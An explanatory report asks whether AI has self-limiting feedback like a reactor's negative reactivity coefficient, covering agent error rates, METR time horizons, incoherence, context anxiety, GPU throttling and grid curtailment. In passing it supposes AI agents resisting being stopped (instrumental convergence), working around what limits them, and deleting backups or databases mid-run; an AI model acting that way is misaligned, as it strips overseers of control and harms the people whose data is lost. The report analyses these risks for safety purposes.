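# Whether AI systems can have self-limiting feedback like a reactor's negative reactivity coefficient

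## What does a negative reactivity coefficient do, and what would count as one in AI?

In a nuclear reactor with a negative reactivity coefficient, a rise in temperature weakens the chain reaction that caused it. Most reactors have this property. It comes from the physics of the fuel and the water around it, so it works without an instrument to detect the heat or an operator to respond, and it is a large part of why a power surge in an ordinary reactor dies down by itself. Artificial intelligence (AI) has its own kinds of growth, as developers build systems that complete longer and harder tasks with less supervision and use those systems to help build the next ones. It is reasonable to ask whether anything in AI weakens its own growth as hot fuel does, but people call several quite different arrangements "self-limiting", and they are easiest to tell apart by comparing them with a reactor.

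### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, which releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the core, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The power holds steady when k is 1, grows when k is higher, and shrinks when it is lower. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, measures how far the core is from that balance. A core at k = 1.002 has a reactivity of about +0.002.

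Even an imbalance that small can raise the power quickly, because the generations are very short. *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, an International Atomic Energy Agency training module for operators of a small research reactor called the TRIGA, gives a typical neutron lifetime of 43 millionths of a second. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a reactivity of +0.002 would multiply the power by about 2.7 roughly every fiftieth of a second. If the core lasted a full second, the power would grow by a factor of around 10²⁰.

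About 0.7% of the neutrons in the same reactor prevent this because they emerge late, from the fragments of split nuclei, over a period that runs from under a second to more than a minute. As long as the added reactivity stays below 0.0070, the prompt neutrons (those that appear at once) cannot sustain the chain reaction alone. Growth then depends on the delayed neutrons, and the same +0.002 takes about twenty seconds to multiply the power by 2.7. That leaves time for a motor to move a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, or for a person to read a dial and act. Engineers call reactivity equal to the delayed fraction one dollar. Above one dollar, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, growth takes milliseconds, and ordinary control machinery is too slow to control it.

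### The coefficient and where it comes from

A reactivity coefficient measures how much reactivity changes when a physical property changes, according to the US Department of Energy's handbook for plant staff, *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993). The property may be the temperature of the fuel or of the moderator, the material (often water) that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The fuel temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity per degree of change in fuel temperature. If it is negative, hotter fuel sustains the reaction less well.

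In most power reactors, the main cause of the negative coefficient is Doppler broadening. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, which seldom splits and mostly absorbs neutrons, especially at certain sharply defined speeds. Neutrons start out fast and pass through these speeds as they slow. In cool fuel, a neutron slightly off one of these speeds usually escapes absorption. Heat makes the nuclei vibrate harder, and since absorption depends on the neutron's speed relative to the nucleus, hot fuel absorbs neutrons over a wider band of speeds. Absorption at the centre of the band weakens as the band spreads, but almost no neutrons were escaping there anyway, so total absorption rises. Fewer neutrons reach the uranium-235, and k falls. This takes a few milliseconds at most, because a surge heats the fuel first. In water-cooled power reactors, the effect is usually between −0.00001 and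 −0.00005 per degree.

The TRIGA has a stronger coefficient by design. In 1956, a group at General Atomics that included the physicists Edward Teller and Freeman Dyson set out to design a reactor that would settle safely even if somebody pulled out all the control rods at once. General Atomics' *TRIGA® History* lists 66 facilities in 24 countries. The fuel is an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel. Those hydrogen atoms vibrate in energy steps of 0.14 electronvolts, several times the energy of a slowed neutron. The hotter the fuel, the more of these atoms can pass a step of energy to a passing neutron. A neutron that gains energy this way travels further before it is absorbed, and a fuel rod is only about as thick as the distance a neutron normally travels, roughly 3 cm. So more neutrons escape into the water between the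 rods, where some are absorbed without splitting anything.

The IAEA attributes 50 to 65% of the coefficient to this escape from the rods, 20 to 30% to neutrons leaking from the core as a whole, and only 15 to 20% to Doppler broadening. It gives −0.0001 per °C as a typical value for the total.

### What the feedback does, in numbers

Take a TRIGA at steady power, where the reactivity is zero, and draw a control rod out far enough to add +0.002. The power rises and the fuel warms. Each degree takes away 0.0001, so after 10 °C half of the added reactivity has gone, and the remainder has gone after 20 °C:

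0.002 − (20 × 0.0001) = 0

The fuel therefore settles about 20 °C hotter and the power stops climbing. A coefficient half as strong would let the fuel settle 40 °C hotter. (The sum assumes that the coefficient is constant over the range, which is roughly true of standard TRIGA fuel, and that the cooling water stays at the same temperature.)

TRIGA operators also deliberately add far more reactivity than that. Starting from a power of a few hundred watts or less, they use compressed air to fire a special rod out of the core within a fraction of a second. In one pulse that the IAEA module reproduces, recorded on 9 January 2003, the operators added $1.994 of reactivity, well above the $1 at which delayed neutrons stop holding the reaction back. The power reached 523 megawatts and stayed above half of that for 21.7 milliseconds. The fuel temperature peaked at 259 °C. The power collapsed without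 any mechanical intervention, because the fuel had become too hot to sustain the surge.

A simple model accounts for the shape of the pulse. The power peaks when the fuel has warmed enough to cancel the reactivity above one dollar. Heat production is then at its highest, so the fuel keeps warming and ends up about twice as far above its starting temperature as it was at the peak. For the 2003 pulse, the typical coefficient gives an average rise across the core of about 70 °C at the peak and 140 °C at the end (the 259 °C was measured at a hot point). In the model, the final temperature does not depend on the neutron lifetime. Another TRIGA fuel, with much more uranium-235, has a neutron lifetime about half as long, so its power climbs faster to a higher peak, but with the same added reactivity and the same coefficient it ends no hotter. The speed of the surge does not affect the final temperature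 here because the heat and the feedback arise in the same place at the same time.

The feedback levels off the reactor's power but does not shut the reactor down, which matters for the comparison with AI. In the worked example, the reactor settles at a power a little over 110 kilowatts higher than before, by the IAEA's rule of thumb. Even after a pulse, a low level of power remains until an automatic scram, the rapid insertion of control rods, cuts it off after a few seconds.

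The other limit is that the reactivity comes back when the core cools. By the same rule of thumb, raising a TRIGA to 1,000 kilowatts uses up about $2.50 of reactivity to overcome the effect of the warmer fuel. As the fuel cools, that $2.50 returns, and something else has to offset it.

### The design rule, and a reactor with the wrong sign

American law requires feedback of this kind in water-cooled nuclear power plants. The general design criteria for these plants are in Appendix A of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. Criterion 11 requires that, in the power operating range, the net effect of the core's "prompt inherent nuclear feedback" be one that "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity". "Net" allows a core to have some positive coefficients if the negative ones outweigh them, and "inherent" excludes anything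 that engineers have added to the core. Criterion 26 requires one of the plant's control systems to be able to hold the cold core below k = 1. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed 2026 rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants deviate from the criteria without an exemption.

A reactivity coefficient can also be positive. The RBMK, the Soviet design that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water in this design mainly absorbs neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer of them while the graphite keeps slowing them, so reactivity rises. The extra power then boils more water, which raises the power further. Engineers call the change in reactivity per unit of steam the void coefficient, and the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* lists its positive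 value and the design of the control rods among the reactor's unsafe features. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident*, an analysis in the proceedings of the American Nuclear Society, traces the start of the surge to that coefficient combined with a fall in pressure at the reactor's inlet. It concludes that the usual Western type, a light-water reactor with relatively little moderator, cannot go through the same sequence. After the accident, Soviet engineers cut the void coefficient from 4.7 to 0.7 times the delayed-neutron fraction.

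### Damping, ceilings and trips

The fuel temperature coefficient is an example of damping, a kind of feedback in which a quantity's growth weakens the cause of that growth. The damping begins with the first degree of warming and gets stronger with each additional degree.

A ceiling is a fixed limit that a process eventually reaches. For example, a TRIGA reactor's licence may cap the excess reactivity that operators load into the core at about $2. The cap limits how bad a surge can be, but a surge below it grows just as fast as it would without the cap.

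A trip is a separate device or decision that stops a process when it crosses a threshold. Criterion 20 requires a protection system that senses accident conditions and starts the shutdown automatically. Unlike damping, a trip can halt the reaction and keep it halted, but it also has more ways to fail. The sensor has to read correctly, someone has to have set the threshold in the right place, and the rods have to go in. Criterion 26 requires a margin in case some rods stick. At Chernobyl the trip made matters worse because the control rods had graphite tips, and the rods initially added reactivity when the operators pressed the emergency button.

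Reactor designers use all of these together, so calling something a ceiling or a trip is not a criticism. The distinction matters because arguments that AI will "limit itself" often rest on a ceiling (electricity is limited) or a trip (somebody will turn it off), and neither weakens growth while it is happening.

### Where damping could arise in AI

Most current AI systems are programs whose behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the program's outputs score well on examples or tasks. Deployment is the use of the trained system for real work, whether by its developer or by customers. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal and observes the results as it goes. Capability here means how difficult a task a system can complete, and autonomy means how long and how widely it acts without a person approving its steps.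 The two often rise together, but a company can leave a weak system running all night or make a strong one wait for approval at every step.

Damping could appear in three places. One is a single run of an agent, where the growing quantity is the amount of work the agent has done since a person last checked. Damping there would mean that the length of the run itself makes further effective action less likely, for instance because mistakes accumulate.

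Another is the agent's motive to continue when people want it to stop, which could weaken or strengthen as the agent becomes more capable. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. It implies that the motive strengthens.

The last place is the use of AI to build better AI, a loop that some writers on AI risk compare with the Chicago Pile, the first artificial reactor. Capability is the quantity that grows here. Damping would mean that each improvement makes the next one so much harder to find that the improved system can't make up for the added difficulty.

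### Four tests

The four conditions below provide one standard for judging the candidates in these three places. They are this report's own, and no nuclear code or paper on AI sets them out together. They draw heavily on the wording of Criterion 11 and on the record of reactors that broke.

**Sign.** The effect has to oppose growth over the whole working range. The RBMK reactor's overall response to a rise in power was negative near full power but positive at low power, where it was running on the night of the Chernobyl accident. In a milder case, TRIGA fuel with extra uranium-235 contains erbium, which absorbs neutrons. The erbium burns away faster than the uranium, so such a core gains about 1.5% in reactivity over the first half of its life before the trend reverses. For AI, the working range has to include systems more capable than today's, so an effect that hampers weak systems but fades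 as they improve fails this test, however strong it looks now.

**Speed.** The effect has to act faster than the growth. Every reactor consumes its own fuel, which lowers reactivity automatically but far too slowly to stop a surge. A well-used 250-kilowatt TRIGA loses so little reactivity this way that its operators add only about one fuel element every second year. Shorter delays matter too. General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages* contrasts its fuel, which responds at once, with aluminium-clad plate fuel, which responds after a delay. The manufacturer is describing a rival product, but the physics is clear. In a plate-fuelled core, the neutrons slow down in the water, so the heat has to get there first. In AI, the growth could last hours in a single run or months in the development of new systems, so the same effect might be fast enough for one and too slow for the other.

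**Independence.** The effect must work without a sensor, a decision or cooperation from the system it limits, and that system must be unable to remove it. Uranium can't alter its own response to heat, and somebody would have to make different fuel to get rid of the TRIGA's coefficient. AI developers can retrain a system until an inconvenient weakness is gone, and they often have commercial reasons to do so. An agent that can write and run code might also be able to work around whatever is slowing it down. Reactor designers don't have to consider whether the core will try to remove its own feedback. Many useful safety measures fail this condition because they are trips, which depend on a sensor or a decision.

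**Size.** The effect has to outweigh the largest plausible disturbance. Reactor engineers, unlike AI researchers, have a record of tests in which they added known amounts of reactivity until the fuel failed. In the SPERT experiments, at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, adding about $2.40 of reactivity damaged water-cooled plates of aluminium-uranium alloy, and $3.60 destroyed the core violently. In a core with a different fuel, uranium dioxide in stainless steel, about $2.70 ruptured two fuel elements and bowed some 140 to 150 others. TRIGA fuel, according to the IAEA, has withstood many pulses of $4.00, and the regulator licensed the prototype for pulses of up to $5.00. Criterion 28 also requires engineers to limit the disturbance itself, meaning how much reactivity a fault can add and how quickly.

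AI has no unit that corresponds to the dollar in reactor physics, and people disagree about what the largest plausible disturbance would be. It could be a new training method that raises capability in one step, or a company's decision to drop the approvals that had limited what a strong system could do. Even when a candidate has the right sign, speed and independence, whether it is large enough will often remain a matter of judgement.

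## Do long unattended runs of an AI agent run down by themselves?

Damping is easiest to look for in a single run of an agent, because researchers can set tasks of different lengths and count how many the agent finishes. Agents finish fewer long tasks than short ones in nearly every such test, so something does limit long runs. Mistakes may pile up, the agent may behave less consistently, or it may stop early as it nears a limit on how much text it can use. But developers have commercial reasons to remove each of these weaknesses.

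### Mistakes that pile up

Most agents run on a language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time, each depending on the ones before. A well-known argument, often associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that errors must therefore accumulate. Let ε be the chance that any one step goes wrong. If the steps are independent and no later step repairs an earlier one, the chance that all T steps go right is (1 − ε)^T. With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and through 500 steps 0.7% of the time.

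The assumption about repair matters most. An agent can run the program it wrote, read the error message and try again. If it catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and it gets through 500 steps 61% of the time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by another model. They judged that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

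Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The same paper introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To find it, the researchers time skilled people on each task (or estimate the time), run the agent on the task several times, and fit a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

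The horizon has grown quickly. In METR's (2026) January table, which uses its current set of tasks, it is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. In May, METR's tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that the horizon doubles every 207 days. The January data gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

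METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the value for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR changed the set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A correction in March then cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. These estimates are for a 50% success rate, which is low. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter, and they had too little data to estimate a 95% horizon with confidence.

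### The half-life model

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford gave the time horizon a simple interpretation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and h is the half-life, the same as METR's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

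With a half-life of one hour, an 8-hour task succeeds 0.4% of the time, because 2^(−8) is about 0.004. With a half-life of 12 hours, the same task succeeds 63% of the time, because 2^(−8/12) is about 0.63. The model gives these success rates for three of the horizons above:

| Half-life | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 50% | 0.4% | about one in a trillion |
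| 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 88% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 94% | 63% | 10% |

Accumulating errors strongly limit an agent with a one-hour half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left alone with a week's work, would almost certainly fail. But the limit weakens as models improve. The implied chance of failing in each human-minute fell from about 1.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, released roughly a year later. An agent with half the failure rate can take on a task twice as long at the same odds, much as a TRIGA with half the coefficient would heat up twice as far. But the TRIGA's coefficient stays roughly constant, while AI developers have been halving the failure rate every few months.

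### Does the failure rate rise during a run?

Damping in the strict sense, like that of the TRIGA's fuel, would also need a failure rate that rises as the run goes on. With a constant rate, an agent that has done seven hours of good work is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first, so the length of the run has not weakened anything.

Ord has since replaced the constant failure rate with one that falls during a task. A later refit of METR's data added a second parameter, k, which describes how the rate changes, so the formula becomes p = 2^(−(t/h)^k). The rate is constant when k is 1, rises when k is larger and falls when k is smaller. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepts the refit's estimates of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. By these estimates, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less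 likely to fail. With k at 0.6 and a one-hour horizon, an 8-hour task succeeds 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% under a constant rate. Ord also observed that k had changed little as models improved, and that the gains had come from a lower failure rate at every point in the task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The average success rate is then 55% for one-hour tasks and 12.5% for eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 55% success at one hour would give less than 1% at eight hours. Each task in the example has a constant failure rate, but the averages look like a rate that falls during a task because the easier tasks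 make up nearly all of the successes at the longer lengths.

Zhao's remedy is to compare the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds with the chance that two attempts at it both succeed. Requiring two successes doubles the accumulated risk. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of the task also doubles the risk, so the two success curves, plotted against task length, are exactly one doubling apart. The curves are closer together if the rate rises during a task, because less than a doubling of length adds the same risk, and further apart if it falls.

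Zhao measured this distance using METR's published results from tens of thousands of individual runs. It was not clearly more than one doubling for any model, so the data give no sign of a falling rate. It was clearly less than one doubling for each of the five strongest models in the older data, which points to a rising rate. The newer data are less clear. The most careful version of the comparison was possible for only five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five showed the same pattern. None of the ten showed it when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people directly.

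This is a single-author preprint, and its main assumption cannot be checked with METR's data. Zhao assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. If longer tasks are also harder in ways that human completion time does not capture, the curves would lie close together even if no agent were wearing down. Testing the assumption would require experiments that stop the same task at several points.

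Two studies that varied the length of tasks directly give a mixed answer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs by nine models. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant proportion with each added step, as the compounding formula predicts. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, which is closer to a ceiling than to damping. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models and reports a faster decline than the formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, finished 75.8% of short tasks and should have finished 33% of tasks four times as long, but finished only 22.2%. The ten models together tell a different story. Their average was 76.3% on short tasks, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones, and the same sum applied to the average would give about 34% for the long tasks. (Averaging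 strong and weak models together explains some of the gap.)

If Zhao is right about the strongest models in the older data, they have a weak form of damping within each run. Even so, those models had longer horizons than the ones before them, and their successors have longer horizons still.

### Behaviour that becomes less consistent

An agent could also stray from its task over a long run without making any one decisive mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of the AI company Anthropic, examines whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. The answer matters for safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that consistently pursues an unwanted goal for a long time.

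The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, a model that answers B every time has only bias, while one that switches among A, B and D has high variance. Incoherence here is the variance divided by the total error, so 0 means every mistake is the same and 1 means the mistakes have no pattern. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the Qwen3 family.

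Incoherence rose with length on all of these tasks. This is partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were markedly more incoherent than shorter ones, although both groups scored about equally well. Software repairs that took more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure, and variance made up a growing share of the error as model size increased. They conclude that when very capable systems fail at very hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than scheming.

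If that held for future systems, it would be a kind of self-limitation, since an agent that cannot stick to a goal cannot pursue a bad one for long. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it can rise while an agent gets better at long tasks, because total error shrinks as models grow. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, four-fifths of it variance. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08 and bias from 0.20 to 0.02.

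The operator can also make the errors less incoherent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts, or giving the model more room to reason, had this effect. In principle, averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. Actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be averaged once an agent has taken them, but a company can still let several copies work separately and use only the best result. The models tested are now several generations old.

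### Does an agent notice that its run is failing?

Operators often cap the number of tokens, the chunks of a few characters that language models read and write, that a run may use. An agent that could tell early that it would not finish within the cap might end its own run. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict this.

The researchers first recorded each agent working without a cap. Then they went through the recording turn by turn, showed the same model its work up to that point and how much it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because they asked afterwards, the estimates didn't add to the run's usage. The five models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for answers to multi-step questions, repairing real software,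 and managing a simulated warehouse. Each model did 128 runs of each task, except for software repair, where it did 64.

Models that did better on the tasks were only slightly better at judging their budgets. The correlation across the 20 combinations of model and task was about 0.35, so one accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the other. The correlation is positive, as damping would require, but in all 20 combinations the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models were more optimistic.

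The warnings also came late. On runs that went on to fail, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their feasibility estimates fell sharply only in the last 20% of the budget, when stopping could save little.

Lin and colleagues then applied a rule that ended a run the first time the model called the task impossible. The rule saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens that failing runs would have used, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because it also ended some runs that would have succeeded. That is a good bargain for an operator who pays by the token. It is still a trip in the sense used for reactors, because a separate rule does the stopping and the model's own estimate is the sensor. With Claude Opus 4.7, the sensor triggered on only 62 of the 169 failing runs. (How agents respond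 to an explicit order to stop at a token limit is a separate question, which belongs with other instructions to shut down.)

Training can improve a model's ability to judge whether a run can still succeed. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-7B, on examples from the box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy at this rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimates of how many more resources a run would need stayed poor, and the skill did not transfer well from one kind of task to another.

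### Context anxiety

Some models wind down without an outside rule. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of an agent's actions fills this window as the agent works. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, coined the phrase "context anxiety" for how Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour changed as it neared the window's limit. The phrase does not imply that the model feels anything.

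In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A stack of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so the researchers could make the task as long as they liked. They gave six models 270 puzzles that fitted comfortably within the models' limits. A separate panel of models flagged the attempts in which a model had written that the task was too much for it.

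These attempts were about 15 percentage points less accurate than others by the same models on puzzles of the same size. The models behind them overestimated their token use by 24%, whereas models that simply attempted the puzzle underestimated it by 19%. Flagged attempts that reached the right answer used 54% more tokens. The behaviour accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those of DeepSeek R1, but only 11% of those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% of those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

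A November 2026 NVIDIA report, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, describes a related pattern in much newer models. Devoto, Vem and colleagues let four models choose when to compact their history, which means replacing part of it with a summary to free up space in the context window, the model's working memory. Most agent software does this automatically when the window is nearly full. The researchers tried windows from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and warned the model when it was running short of space.

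With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the warning by finishing up and giving an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and continued. The models had instructions to consider compacting only when the window was 85% full, and most waited until about then. When the researchers removed that instruction, the median first compaction came when a 128,000-token window was 16% full for Opus 5.5 and 29% full for Kimi K3. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it came at 40% of a window twice that size. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. Compacting early lowered the scores of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 8 points at the larger windows. The tests covered only 90 research questions and 22 data-science competitions, and a shrunken window only approximates a long run.

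Devoto and colleagues use the term for early compaction, but compacting makes room for a run to continue, whereas wrapping up ends it. With a good summary, an agent that compacts can continue well past the point where its window would have overflowed. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol choose when to compact raised its score on the research questions from 21% to 56% with a 32,000-token window. Only wrapping up could help to limit a run, and only one of the four models did much of it.

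### Do developers train it away?

The evidence suggests that they can. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, on successful attempts that contained no complaint about a lack of room. The share of flagged attempts fell from 28% to 12% on 5-disk puzzles and from 63% to 34% on 7-disk ones. Accuracy on the 7-disk puzzles rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so the trained model gave up less often but still failed to solve most of them.

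Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) addressed early compaction in *ContextBudget*. They showed a model how much of its context window remained and rewarded it only for runs that answered correctly without overflowing the window, which they shrank from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens during training. The model learned to keep its full history while it had room and to compress harder as room ran out. On tasks that bundled 16 questions together, a small model trained this way scored 1.6 times as high as the best rival method.

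Training can also produce the behaviour. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for each problem, which Devoto and colleagues suggest may have taught it to economise even when it has plenty of space. A developer that wanted cautious, short-running agents could do the same on purpose. The training experiments used small open models, so they show that training can change the behaviour, but not what any company has done to its commercial models. Still, developers have a commercial reason to avoid it, because an agent that abandons solvable tasks loses customers. Long runs also use more money and electricity, which gives the operator a reason to stop them but doesn't change how the agent itself behaves.

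### A failed run may still be running

The time horizon records whether an agent finished its task. An agent that failed may have stopped, or it may have gone on issuing commands for another hour, confident that it was nearly done. The late warnings in Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that the second case is common. Unlike a reactor's feedback, which lowers the power itself, accumulated errors lower the chance that the work is correct, and the agent can keep its access to files, accounts and other machines the whole time.

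Under the compounding formula, longer runs are more likely to include a harmful mistake. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a seriously harmful mistake, a run of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance. A harmful act can also be short. An agent that almost never completes a week's work can still delete a database, because that takes one command.

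### How the three candidates do on the four tests

Accumulating errors have the wrong sign, because the failure rate falls as capability rises and the feedback has to work in stronger systems too. Incoherence may grow with scale on the hardest questions, but the trend is noisy and total error still shrinks. Context anxiety does not follow capability closely. Opus 5.5 wraps up early and GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same year, mostly does not, which suggests that the difference comes from how each company trained its model.

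Errors and incoherence act fast enough to limit a run, because they take effect during that run. An agent's own judgement that it is failing usually comes too late to be of much use.

**Independence.** The best thing about errors as a safeguard is that they need no sensor or decision. But developers can remove them, and an agent that tests its own work removes some during the run. Context anxiety is even less independent, since a single instruction postponed compaction in most of the models that Devoto and colleagues tried. The early-stopping rule fails this test because it is a trip, which needs a sensor and a decision.

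Errors make a weak agent very unlikely to finish a very long task. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would finish only 1.6% of tasks that take a person 72 hours. But it would finish 94% of one-hour tasks, and an hour of skilled human work is enough to do serious damage. If the half-life keeps doubling about every four months, agents would be finishing half of the 72-hour tasks within a year.

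## Can limits on power and computing supply the feedback?

Nothing inside an agent reliably winds down a long run, but every run depends on chips that use electricity and give off heat. Those chips have a feedback that closely resembles a reactor's, because a processor slows down when it gets too hot. Grid operators and governments can also limit how much electricity or computing AI gets, and long runs cost money.

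### A processor that overheats

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do a great many multiplications at once. A high-end GPU can draw 700 watts, and nearly all of that turns into heat, as Lu, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETCInfer*. A clock sets the pace of the work, and the power that goes into switching the transistors depends on the voltage V and the clock frequency f:

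P ∝ V² × f

A faster clock needs a roughly proportional rise in voltage, so a chip's dynamic power, the part used to switch its transistors, grows with about the cube of the frequency, according to *GreenLLM* (2025). Slowing the clock by 20% cuts dynamic power by about half (0.8³ = 0.51).

Thermal throttling relies on this relation. A chip that nears its temperature limit lowers its clock speed and voltage until it has cooled to a safe range. Texas Instruments (2020), which makes temperature sensors, says most processors do this automatically. According to a user's readout in *Clock/Performance of Tesla T4 on linux*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one data-centre card slows down at 93 °C and shuts off at 96 °C. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2023) lists other conditions that cut the clock by half or more, including excessive power draw and a braking signal from the server's power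 supply.

A thermal throttle needs a sensor, and it does nothing until the chip reaches a temperature that an engineer chose. In reactor terms, it is a trip that resets itself. The silicon alone would offer little protection, because hotter transistors leak more current, which adds heat.

Throttling also neither changes nor responds to what an AI system is trying to do. A slowed chip does the same arithmetic, so the model produces the same text more slowly. The chip's heat depends on how much arithmetic it does, so an agent deleting a company's backups heats its chip no more than one doing the same amount of arithmetic to summarise a meeting.

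Operators also work to avoid throttling, because it slows service to their customers. Lu and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts when each GPU will overheat and lowers its clock speed or workload beforehand. In their tests, it cut exposure to throttling by up to 92.9% and met its response-time targets more than 99% of the time, even in a room at 48 °C.

### Power caps on chips

An operator can also cap each GPU's power draw, but in much everyday use the chip never reaches the cap. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested caps from 700 watts down to 280 on an NVIDIA H200. When the chip was generating text for one user, or fairly short texts for many, it drew only 147 to 292 watts, and the cap changed its speed by less than 3%. The chip spends most of that time fetching the model's numerical settings from memory, which a faster clock doesn't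 speed up. When the chip generated long texts for many users at once, a 280-watt cap slowed some models by up to 44%.

Newer chips behave similarly. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a model answering one request at a time produced about 48 tokens per second under every power cap from 400 to 600 watts. At 300 watts, its speed fell by a factor of 3.1, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400 watts. A moderate cap therefore has very little effect on an operator, and a cap severe enough to hold an agent back would also waste energy.

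### Cutting the power to a whole site

Texas has gone furthest in writing limits on data centres' electricity into law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, requires utilities to be able to cut off most large customers that connect after 2025 when a power shortage leads the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, to order blackouts. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves, it can also order new sites of 75 megawatts or more to either cut their demand or run their backup generators, if those generators can supply at least half of the site's demand. A data centre that runs its generators can keep most or all of its computers on.

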